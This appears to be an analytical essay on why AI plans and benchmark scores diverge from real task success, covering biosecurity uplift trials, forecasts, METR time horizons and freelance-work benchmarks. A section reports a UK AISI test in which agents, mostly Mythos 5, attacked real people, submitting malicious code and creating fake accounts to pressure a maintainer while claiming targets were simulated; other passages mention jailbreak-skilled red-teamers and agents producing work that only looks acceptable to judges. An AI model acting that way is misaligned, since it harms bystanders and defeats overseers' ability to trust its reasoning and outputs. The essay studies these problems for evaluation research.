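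Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers. Olvera's argument about mentorship concerns someone working alone, and the figures are weaker evidence about that case. The Active Site trial is more relevant because its participants had no one to teach them.

Its results partly support both sides. Within eight weeks, 55% of the internet group managed to grow cells, a standard example of a skill that people supposedly have to learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed and regard the result as a challenge to that assumption. However, about a fifth of all participants never met the standard for measuring liquids, the most basic task, and few completed the later tasks.

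The recount partly supports Jia and colleagues. In the original figures, 79% of people with a seemingly correct plan failed to assemble the DNA, which suggested a formidable practical barrier. The recount lowers this to 59%, so most still failed. Mak is an author of both SecureBio pieces, so the recount isn't from a neutral party, but it is based on notebook entries that others could check.

The AI group's largest lead was in growing cells, a very hands-on task, and it had no lead in assembling DNA, where the crucial choices could be made at a computer. These results also fit poorly with the simple view that AI can supply explicit knowledge but not tacit knowledge. The differences are uncertain, but they suggest that AI can help with some practical skills and that its mistakes on explicit problems were an important obstacle in 2025.

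Technology can also make some tacit knowledge easier to share. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information and communication technology has already made some of it less tacit, and the participants' preference for YouTube is consistent with that. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be materially lowering the barrier posed by expertise and tacit knowledge, but their evidence comes entirely from digital tasks, and they acknowledge that its relevance to physical laboratories is an open question.

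The harder skills in Jia and colleagues' table involve judgement more than dexterity, so AI might eventually supply them. Researchers have begun to test this without novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Choosing the next experiment appears harder, since the agents that Reilly and colleagues tested interpreted previous experiments well but rarely chose the right one to do next.

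A trial could measure the practical barrier more directly by giving one group a protocol that experts had already checked. Most failures in that group would have to come from execution, and comparing it with a group that relied on AI would show how much the quality of the advice mattered. It would also help, as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, to split the work into segments that everyone attempts, even if they failed the one before. In the Active Site trial, people who couldn't grow cells never got to show whether they could have produced the virus.

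## What plan quality says about danger

Although researchers can let beginners try to produce a harmless virus, they can't let anyone try to build a weapon. Many assessments of AI risk therefore evaluate only plans. Volunteers write a plan for all or part of an attack, and experts grade it. Because nobody carries out the plans, researchers can't check whether those with the best grades would have worked.

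### Attack plans written with and without AI

Mouton, Lucas and Guest describe one such study, by RAND, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult, in one of four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two language models from 2023, which RAND calls LLM A and LLM B.

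Four biologists and four security specialists then graded the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged biological feasibility, the security specialists judged operational feasibility, and RAND combined the two:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula, the geometric mean, penalises lopsided plans. One plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was √5.625 = 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

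| Access | Plans | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 |

On average, the plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). But twelve plans are too few to support a firm conclusion. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better, and a gain of 0.8 would be substantial when the average is around 3.5. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the study was too limited to be treated as conclusive.

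Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to AI. RAND gave three extra teams one of the scenarios and access to a language model. Two of these teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest of all 15 plans. The third was skilled at getting around models' safeguards and had the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to careful reading of academic papers.

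The third team's high score also came from an easier grading process. For the other plans, the experts met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest grades, and then graded again, which lowered scores by more than 0.5 on average. A similar drop would have left the third team at about 4.7, behind another team's 5.11.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, which are now many generations old. In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that newer models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. They support this with examples of the models' guidance, but these can't show whether a person could follow it.

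### Anthropic's acquisition trial

Anthropic used a shorter planning test when it assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the AI-assisted participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The institute found no comparable trial at the other six AI companies it reviewed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

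Removing the safeguards avoided a serious problem in the RAND study, where LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions and its users went back to searching the web. RAND's result for LLM A therefore reflects the model's refusals as well as its knowledge. Anthropic's design tests the knowledge more directly, but two days is much less time than a determined group would have, and acquiring materials is only part of building a weapon.

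Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's testing, lists the trial alongside expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit harmful help), long virology tasks and knowledge questions. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against misuse and theft of the model, and called the decision precautionary. Because of better results on its evaluations, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons.

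That is a much weaker claim than saying the model would enable them to do it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether such tests measure the real danger at all. The tests could still be a reasonable basis for precautions, because a company can conclude that a model hasn't been shown to be safe even if nobody has proved it dangerous.

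### Why a good plan can overstate the danger

A dangerous project fails if any essential step fails, but grades tend to reward plans for the steps they get right. Under RAND's formula, a plan with a 1 for biology and a 9 for operations would have a viability of 3, the same as a plan with a 3 for each. By RAND's definition, a plan that deserves a 1 is entirely unworkable, however good its logistics are. Similarly, if a rubric gave one point for each of ten essential steps, a plan with nine sound steps would score 90% but could not succeed.

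Even a plan with no such flaw may be unlikely to work, because small chances of error add up over many steps. A grader who considers each step separately could reasonably call them all feasible.

Graders also miss errors, which makes a plan look more dangerous than it is. RAND's scores fell after the meeting, presumably because some experts had noticed flaws that others had overlooked. The eight people at the meeting may still have missed some, since the people described earlier who rated household plans approved many that had gaps.

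Similarly, choosing the right tool is often easier than using it. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, asked agents built on seven leading models which specialist biology software suited a task. Many of the models scored around 80% when the question only described a function, but all of them did worse when it placed the task within a larger project.

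The researchers then had agents operate two of these programs on simple test tasks. The agents often succeeded, but most could not do so consistently, and many failures came from mishandling data or mistakes in working unsupervised. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues still think the results justify further testing, because the agents could already do much of the initial work that normally requires an expert.

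The historical record also suggests that execution is hard. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. Only 36 used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those was zero. But most of that record predates capable AI models, and it can't show how many groups gave up because they lacked a plan rather than skill. Rare attacks can also matter a great deal if they could kill very large numbers of people.

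### What forecasters expected

In the Active Site trial, AI access did not help beginners complete the full set of laboratory tasks. This result can be used to check expert intuition. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 77 people made before they knew the outcome. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecast of how many participants would complete all three core tasks.

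| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | 
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI to help, and all overestimated how many people would succeed with it.

These forecasters faced much the same question as someone who reads an impressive plan. They had to guess how far models' strong results on written biology tests would carry over to a laboratory, and most guessed too high. OpenAI's o3, for instance, had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to Luca Righetti's article for METR.

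Some of the error had nothing to do with AI. The virologists expected 30% of beginners to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual rate, so they seem to have underestimated how hard their own work is for a newcomer. Some forecasters may also have overestimated the advice. A later analysis traced many of the DNA-assembly failures to wrong choices of materials, so the forecasts don't show that everyone had good advice and carried it out badly.

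The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

They then imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and their median estimate of the outbreak risk in that case was 0.7%. They thought a fivefold advantage in the laboratory would only about double the risk, which makes sense if they saw laboratory skill as one of several obstacles. These are opinions about an event with little precedent, and the trial can't test their accuracy.

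### Why a plan's grade can understate the danger

A poor grade for a plan is reassuring only if success depends on the plan as written. As earlier sections showed, agents often succeed without a good written plan because they see the result of each action and adjust. People can also succeed this way.

A grade also describes a plan only as it was submitted. None of RAND's plans reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale, but a 5 on that scale means a plan has several modest flaws that require some attention. Someone carrying out such a plan might find and fix those flaws. The web agents described earlier completed more tasks after revising their plans, even though the new plans matched the human ones less closely.

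Tests may also fail to bring out what a model can do. RAND's participants complained that LLM A was hard to get useful answers from and LLM B was slow and needed a lot of fact-checking. Part of Righetti's concern about laboratory trials, described earlier, was that participants may not use AI well. He adds that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial held soon after a model's release will miss that improvement.

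Models can now do some of the specialist work themselves, so users are less limited by their own skill. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefense newsletter, describes a small case study by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. An AI engineer with no biology experience used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to adapt a specialist biology model over two days. One engineer is very limited evidence, and the work happened entirely on a computer, where this person was already skilled. Still, testing only the engineer's ability to write a plan for the work would probably have underestimated what they could do with an agent.

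### Repeated attempts

A small chance of success can become a large one if a person can keep trying. Let q be the chance that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − q)^n, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Someone who fails 95% of the time (q = 0.05) has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (n = 20), since 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

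In this formula, the 5.2% success rate in the Active Site trial could stand for the chance that one beginner succeeds, but not the chance that a single try succeeds, because participants could repeat each task as often as they liked for eight weeks. If twenty beginners worked separately and their chances were independent, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of them completed the tasks. But if they all consulted the same model and it gave them the same wrong advice, they might all fail.

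Independence between tries is a strong assumption, even for one person. In every row of the next table, the chance on the first try is 5%. The table shows how much the result of 20 tries depends on what happens after the first.

| What happens over 20 tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| The tries are independent | 64% |
| One plan in ten is sound and works half the time; the others never work | 10% |
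| The chance of success rises by one percentage point after every failure | 96% |
| Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the effort | 21% |

The second row is the most relevant to plan quality. Repeated attempts can make up for bad luck and clumsy execution, but not for an unsound plan that the person follows the same way every time. The third row describes someone who learns from failure and might also use AI to work out what went wrong.

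The last row covers cases in which a failed try leads to an arrest, an injury or an empty bank account. If d is the chance that a failure ends the effort, the chance of ever succeeding, with no limit on the number of tries, is

P(ever succeeding) = q / (q + (1 − q)d)

With q = 0.05 and d = 0.2, the chance of eventual success is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. Allowing more than 20 tries would hardly raise it, because by then the effort has almost certainly either succeeded or failed for good. If every failure is final, d equals 1 and the chance stays at 5%.

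A failed attempt can also cause harm. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of an accident that hurts bystanders. Over 20 tries, the chance of at least one accident is 33%, even if the person never achieves what they set out to do. A low grade for a plan does not rule out these accidents, and bad design may make them more likely.

Repeating an attempt is generally easier on a computer than in a laboratory. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from AISI, reports on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18.

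One of those failures doesn't show that the model couldn't carry out the attack. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97%. The simulation could start again after a failure, but against a real company the later attempts might be much harder, because defenders could notice the first one and respond.

### When stated judgement doesn't predict conduct

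Grading a model's plans can't show what an agent will do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. UK AISI encountered this problem in a July 2026 cybersecurity test, where agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, says that in 10 of 122 runs across several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

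Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times. Anthropic's cyber safeguards for general releases were switched off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

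In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why this had happened, and questioned the model about what the test allowed. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and its reasons were invalid. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

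Mythos 5's answers therefore did not reliably predict its actions, so someone who had only interviewed it about acceptable conduct might have been wrongly reassured. In the button-pressing game described earlier, a model also worked out the right choice and then made a different one, but the consequences here could have been far worse.

The invalid reasons also make it harder to supervise agents by reading their reasoning. If an agent writes that its target is only part of a test, a supervisor might dismiss the behaviour as harmless role-play. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model has written in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

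### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Failing a planning test can be good evidence that a model is safe, because a dangerous model would probably pass. Passing is usually only weak evidence of danger, because many models that can't help anyone carry out the plan would also pass.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would give beginners a large advantage. Suppose also that 95% of models like that would pass the planning test, and that 60% of the other models would pass too. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is dangerous after each result:

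P(dangerous | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 28%

P(dangerous | fail) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 3%

A pass raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 28%, and a fail lowers it to 3%. But a fail is weaker evidence when the test doesn't bring out the model's abilities well. If refusals and poor prompting made 30% of dangerous models fail instead of 5%, a fail would lower the estimate only to 16%. This objection applies to the RAND study, at least for the model that kept refusing.

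A fail is also weak evidence about routes to harm that the test doesn't cover. The Active Site trial studied beginners in a laboratory, so it can't rule out that a model would help experts. In the behaviour that AISI saw, the agent acted on its own, and no test of how well a model helps people plan attacks could have ruled that out.

For several years, models did worse than experts on biology tests, which helped companies rule out a large risk. Righetti argues that the tests no longer help in this way because models now beat experts on most of them. Passing was never clear evidence that a model was dangerous, and if nearly every new model passes whether or not it is dangerous, a pass barely changes the estimate of risk.

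Trials with real people can come closer to showing that a model is dangerous. If beginners with AI repeatedly complete a demanding set of laboratory tasks that beginners without it can't, that is direct evidence that the model gives them something they lacked. It still wouldn't prove that anyone could build a weapon, because the trial provides the laboratory and materials and uses a harmless virus. A trial that finds no effect doesn't rule out danger either, since it may have been too small or its participants may have used AI badly.

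### Pairing written tests with trials

Righetti proposes repeating laboratory trials about every six months. Companies would still run written tests on every model because they are quick. If a trial included several models, researchers could see whether those with higher written test scores also helped beginners more. Companies could then use that relationship to interpret new models' scores until the next trial.

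This leaves a period in which a model may be more dangerous than its developer realises. Righetti accepts the delay when misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the company can reverse its decision, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. The argument doesn't hold if a few months of misuse could be catastrophic, or if anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer can't take them back.

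Righetti considers money a smaller obstacle to such trials than finding people who can organise them well. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between Righetti's figures for two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Researchers can reuse a benchmark, but much of that advantage disappears if new models beat it within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

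He also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because building and testing them takes months. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says that its previous model did not require the stricter protections, but that the company began preparing them because it expected a later model might.

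The hardest trials, which would test whether AI helps a team of experts create something new, have yet to be designed. Participants would be difficult to recruit, and there would be no established procedure to measure success against. These trials would also need closer oversight than a study in which beginners grow cells. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting them now, since the first attempts will probably need several rounds of improvement.

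## How the gap has changed across model generations

Many of the studies described so far tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the gap they found may no longer exist. Whether it has narrowed depends on how one measures it. Suppose planning scores rise from 60% to 95% between two generations, and task success from 10% to 60%. The difference between them falls only from 50 points to 35, but the ratio of success to planning rises from 0.17 to 0.63.

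The gap can then reappear when people give the newer model longer tasks. If a task has four parts and the model has a 60% chance of completing each, it completes all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4).

| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, tasks four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning score | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Task success | 10% | 60% | 13% |
| Difference | 50 points | 35 points | 77 points |
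| Success divided by planning | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Both measures require the two scores to cover the same tasks, which they rarely do. When they do, the gap can be negative. In Sun and colleagues' revision experiment, the judge marked 35% of GPT-4o's original customer-service plans correct, but the agent earned 56% of the possible reward with them.

### METR's time horizon

METR, whose data Ord and Zhao analysed, measures success without scoring plans at all. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages their successful times to get each task's length. An agent then tries every task six times, reviewers look for runs that cheated the scoring, and METR fits a curve that predicts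 success from length. One way to write the curve is

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if b is smaller, it is a smaller fraction.

The table gives METR's estimates for four models from 2025. The 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The figures for o3 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results.

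| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% divided by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

Between the first and last of these models, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon did not quite double. Agents became able to complete much longer tasks, but not reliably. METR says that the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar over the longer run, and the ratio between the two horizons is noisy for any one model. Still, the longest 80% horizon in early 2026 was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, while the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 12 hours.

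That 12-hour figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR came to consider any measurement above 16 hours on that task set unreliable. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), draws on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

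Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons was probably less impressive than it looked, and the later growth more impressive.

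AISI found change in the same direction on different tasks. It reports that the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take an expert an hour or more, while the best models of mid-2025 completed over 40%.

### Three generations side by side

The next table lists planning scores beside end-to-end results. The planning column shows the share of complete plans that the judge in the Agent Planning Benchmark marked correct. SWE-bench Verified uses the 500 software bugs described earlier, OSWorld uses short desktop tasks, and the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects. A dash means the table has no comparable figure.

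| Model | Correct plans | SWE-bench Verified | 50% horizon | OSWorld | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 19.5% | 33% | About 9 minutes | 12% (GPT-4) | — |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 74.5% | 75% | 2 hours 17 minutes | — | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 64.1% | 77% | 1 hour 53 minutes | 61% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | No fair pair | 88.6% | — | 83.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | No fair pair | 95.0% | — | — | 15.8% |
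| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | No fair pair | — | About a working week | — | — |

Developers reported their own SWE-bench figures for 2024 and 2025, and Digital Applied (2026) collected those for 2026. OSWorld's creators corrected some of its tasks in 2025, so the 12% is not strictly comparable with the later scores. The 2025 figures for the Remote Labor Index come from United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*.

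GPT-5's row shows why a single number for the gap would mislead. GPT-5 writes correct plans about as often as it fixes bugs in SWE-bench, so by that measure it has no gap, but its success rate on freelance projects is 73 points below its planning score. Neither comparison is fair, because the tasks in the planning benchmark are unlike both software bugs and week-long freelance projects.

No 2026 model has a score on the same planning test. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the goal with 39% of its plans in the formal satellite problems described earlier, but putting that figure in the first column would make it seem to plan worse than GPT-5. On other planning tests, the best 2026 models have close to perfect scores. The table therefore gives stronger evidence about success, which has risen on every measure, than about the gap.

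The size of the gap depends as much on task difficulty as on model generation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 20.6% on the longer desktop tasks described earlier, even though agents' scores on OSWorld's short tasks suggest that they have nearly mastered desktop work.

### Freelance projects and a simulated business

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do work that someone once paid for. Its 240 projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis, and each comes with the client's instructions and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work by comparing it with the professional's. Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, uses a majority vote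 of three evaluators.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 projects, up from six. An early figure of 16.1% covered only 218 of the projects.

One of the projects asks for a new version of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another project asks for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed.

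The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects' human working time increased, so the center concluded that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. Compounding small errors can't be the main reason for these failures, because then the longest projects would be the hardest.

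Vending-Bench 2 instead tests whether an agent can keep a business going. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to order stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

Agents start with $500. Andon Labs, which makes the benchmark, reported average final balances of about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It estimates that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest balance when the benchmark launched, yet it completed only 1.25% of the Remote Labor Index projects, less than several other models. Staying solvent for a simulated year evidently requires different abilities from producing a drawing that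 a client would accept.

### What produced the gains

Agents changed in several ways at once between 2024 and 2026. Developers trained models to reason before acting, used reinforcement learning on whole tasks, and built software that manages memory, checks results and lets agents run for longer. Most comparisons between generations mix the effects of these changes.

The evidence is clearest for reasoning, because researchers can switch it on and off within a single model. Sinha and colleagues did this in the running-total experiments and found that models could carry out many more steps when they reasoned first. The task required no planning, so the result isolates the effect of reasoning on execution.

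The evidence that reinforcement learning drove the gains is more circumstantial. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. It found no acceleration on a machine-learning benchmark that gave models no outside tools, although its data included only about a year from before reasoning models appeared. This pattern would be expected if reinforcement learning drove the gains, but companies also concentrated other kinds of effort on programming and mathematics.

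Better software around the model has improved results. On SWE-bench, AISI compared the strongest models in a very simple agent loop with the strongest models in the best software outside developers had built for them. The advantage was largest in late 2024, when the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. That advantage has since shrunk, possibly because models now do what the software used to do, or because the benchmark leaves little room for improvement. On short desktop tasks, the tracking software described earlier still added ten points in 2026 with the same model.

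The effects of checking and longer runs are harder to separate. For its latest results on freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety had an independent critic open each piece of work, compare it with the client's instructions and send it back for revision. The center says this improved results but doesn't say by how much. Agents also had up to 24 hours and a $50 budget per project, which the center raised to $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The larger budget may therefore explain part of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

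METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, comes closer to isolating the effect of the model. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covers only one task. Because it measures people and models working together, it can't show whether the newer model contributed better plans or better execution.

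### Passing a test and doing the job

All of these scores depend on what counts as success. Automatic tests of an agent's code, like the plan checkers described earlier, miss any fault that nobody thought to test for.

In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model wrote code that passed all the tests on 38% of them. METR's researchers then read the passing code and found none of it ready to merge into the project, because it had too few tests of its own, poor documentation or untidy formatting. They estimated that each piece needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken to do the whole task.

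In a follow-up published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code from newer agents, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents couldn't respond to comments, as a human programmer normally would, and many of the rejected submissions might have needed only small changes. The result also can't be applied directly to Fable 5's 95%, since newer models may write cleaner code. But it means the rise from 33% to 95% on SWE-bench overstates, by an unknown amount, how much of agents' work is ready to use.

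These faults don't fit neatly into either of the two losses. The agent had a plan that would pass the tests and carried it out, but it missed part of the goal. The maintainers wanted code that other people could work with, which the tests didn't check.

The same problem affects automatic judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until its average matched theirs for four earlier agents. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%. Newer models had improved faster at producing work that looked acceptable than at producing work that was acceptable. The judge would have had to open the 3D file to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was a fake, and current agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

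A success rate also may not show how consistently an agent succeeds on the same task. METR describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needed it to succeed on every attempt could rely on it for only about a third of these tasks, and wouldn't know in advance which ones.

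Models show this kind of inconsistency even on very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right across repeated tries and close variants.

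Occasional independent errors could explain that drop without any special weakness in the models. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each version of a question correctly would get all five versions right 86% of the time. The lower score is still the relevant one for an agent that has to do many easy things in a row. Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from misreading images, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Agents that work from screenshots may therefore benefit less from better reasoning than agents that work with code.

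### Has the gap closed or moved?

Agents have closed most of the gap on short tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks. The best of them now fix nearly all the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and complete more than four in five of OSWorld's short tasks, so relatively few of their plans for such tasks can be failing. The gap is still wide on longer tasks, though the freelance projects show that length is only part of the reason. The biggest change is in which output misleads people. In 2022 it was usually a plan that looked right but failed when someone tried it, while by late 2026 it is often finished work that looks right until someone competent inspects it.

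Benchmarks that report partial progress show how close agents can come without succeeding. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* covers 30 programming tasks and gives each agent a pass rate and a completion rate, which measures how close each attempt came to a full solution. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a completion rate of 82.2% but passed only 28% of the tasks. In November, Android Developers listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a completion rate of 80.9% and a pass rate of 40%. Both agents typically completed most of a task but not all of it. With so few tasks, the difference between their pass rates could be chance.

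Results on office work are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Brand and Burnham (2026) had already warned in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could do a whole job, because each project is self-contained.

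Models have improved less at work that requires judgement than at work with a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The plan itself may be the weak point in evaluation design, which consists largely of deciding what to do. In TasteVal, by contrast, a model chose experiments more efficiently than experts, but the tasks gave it quick and measurable results.

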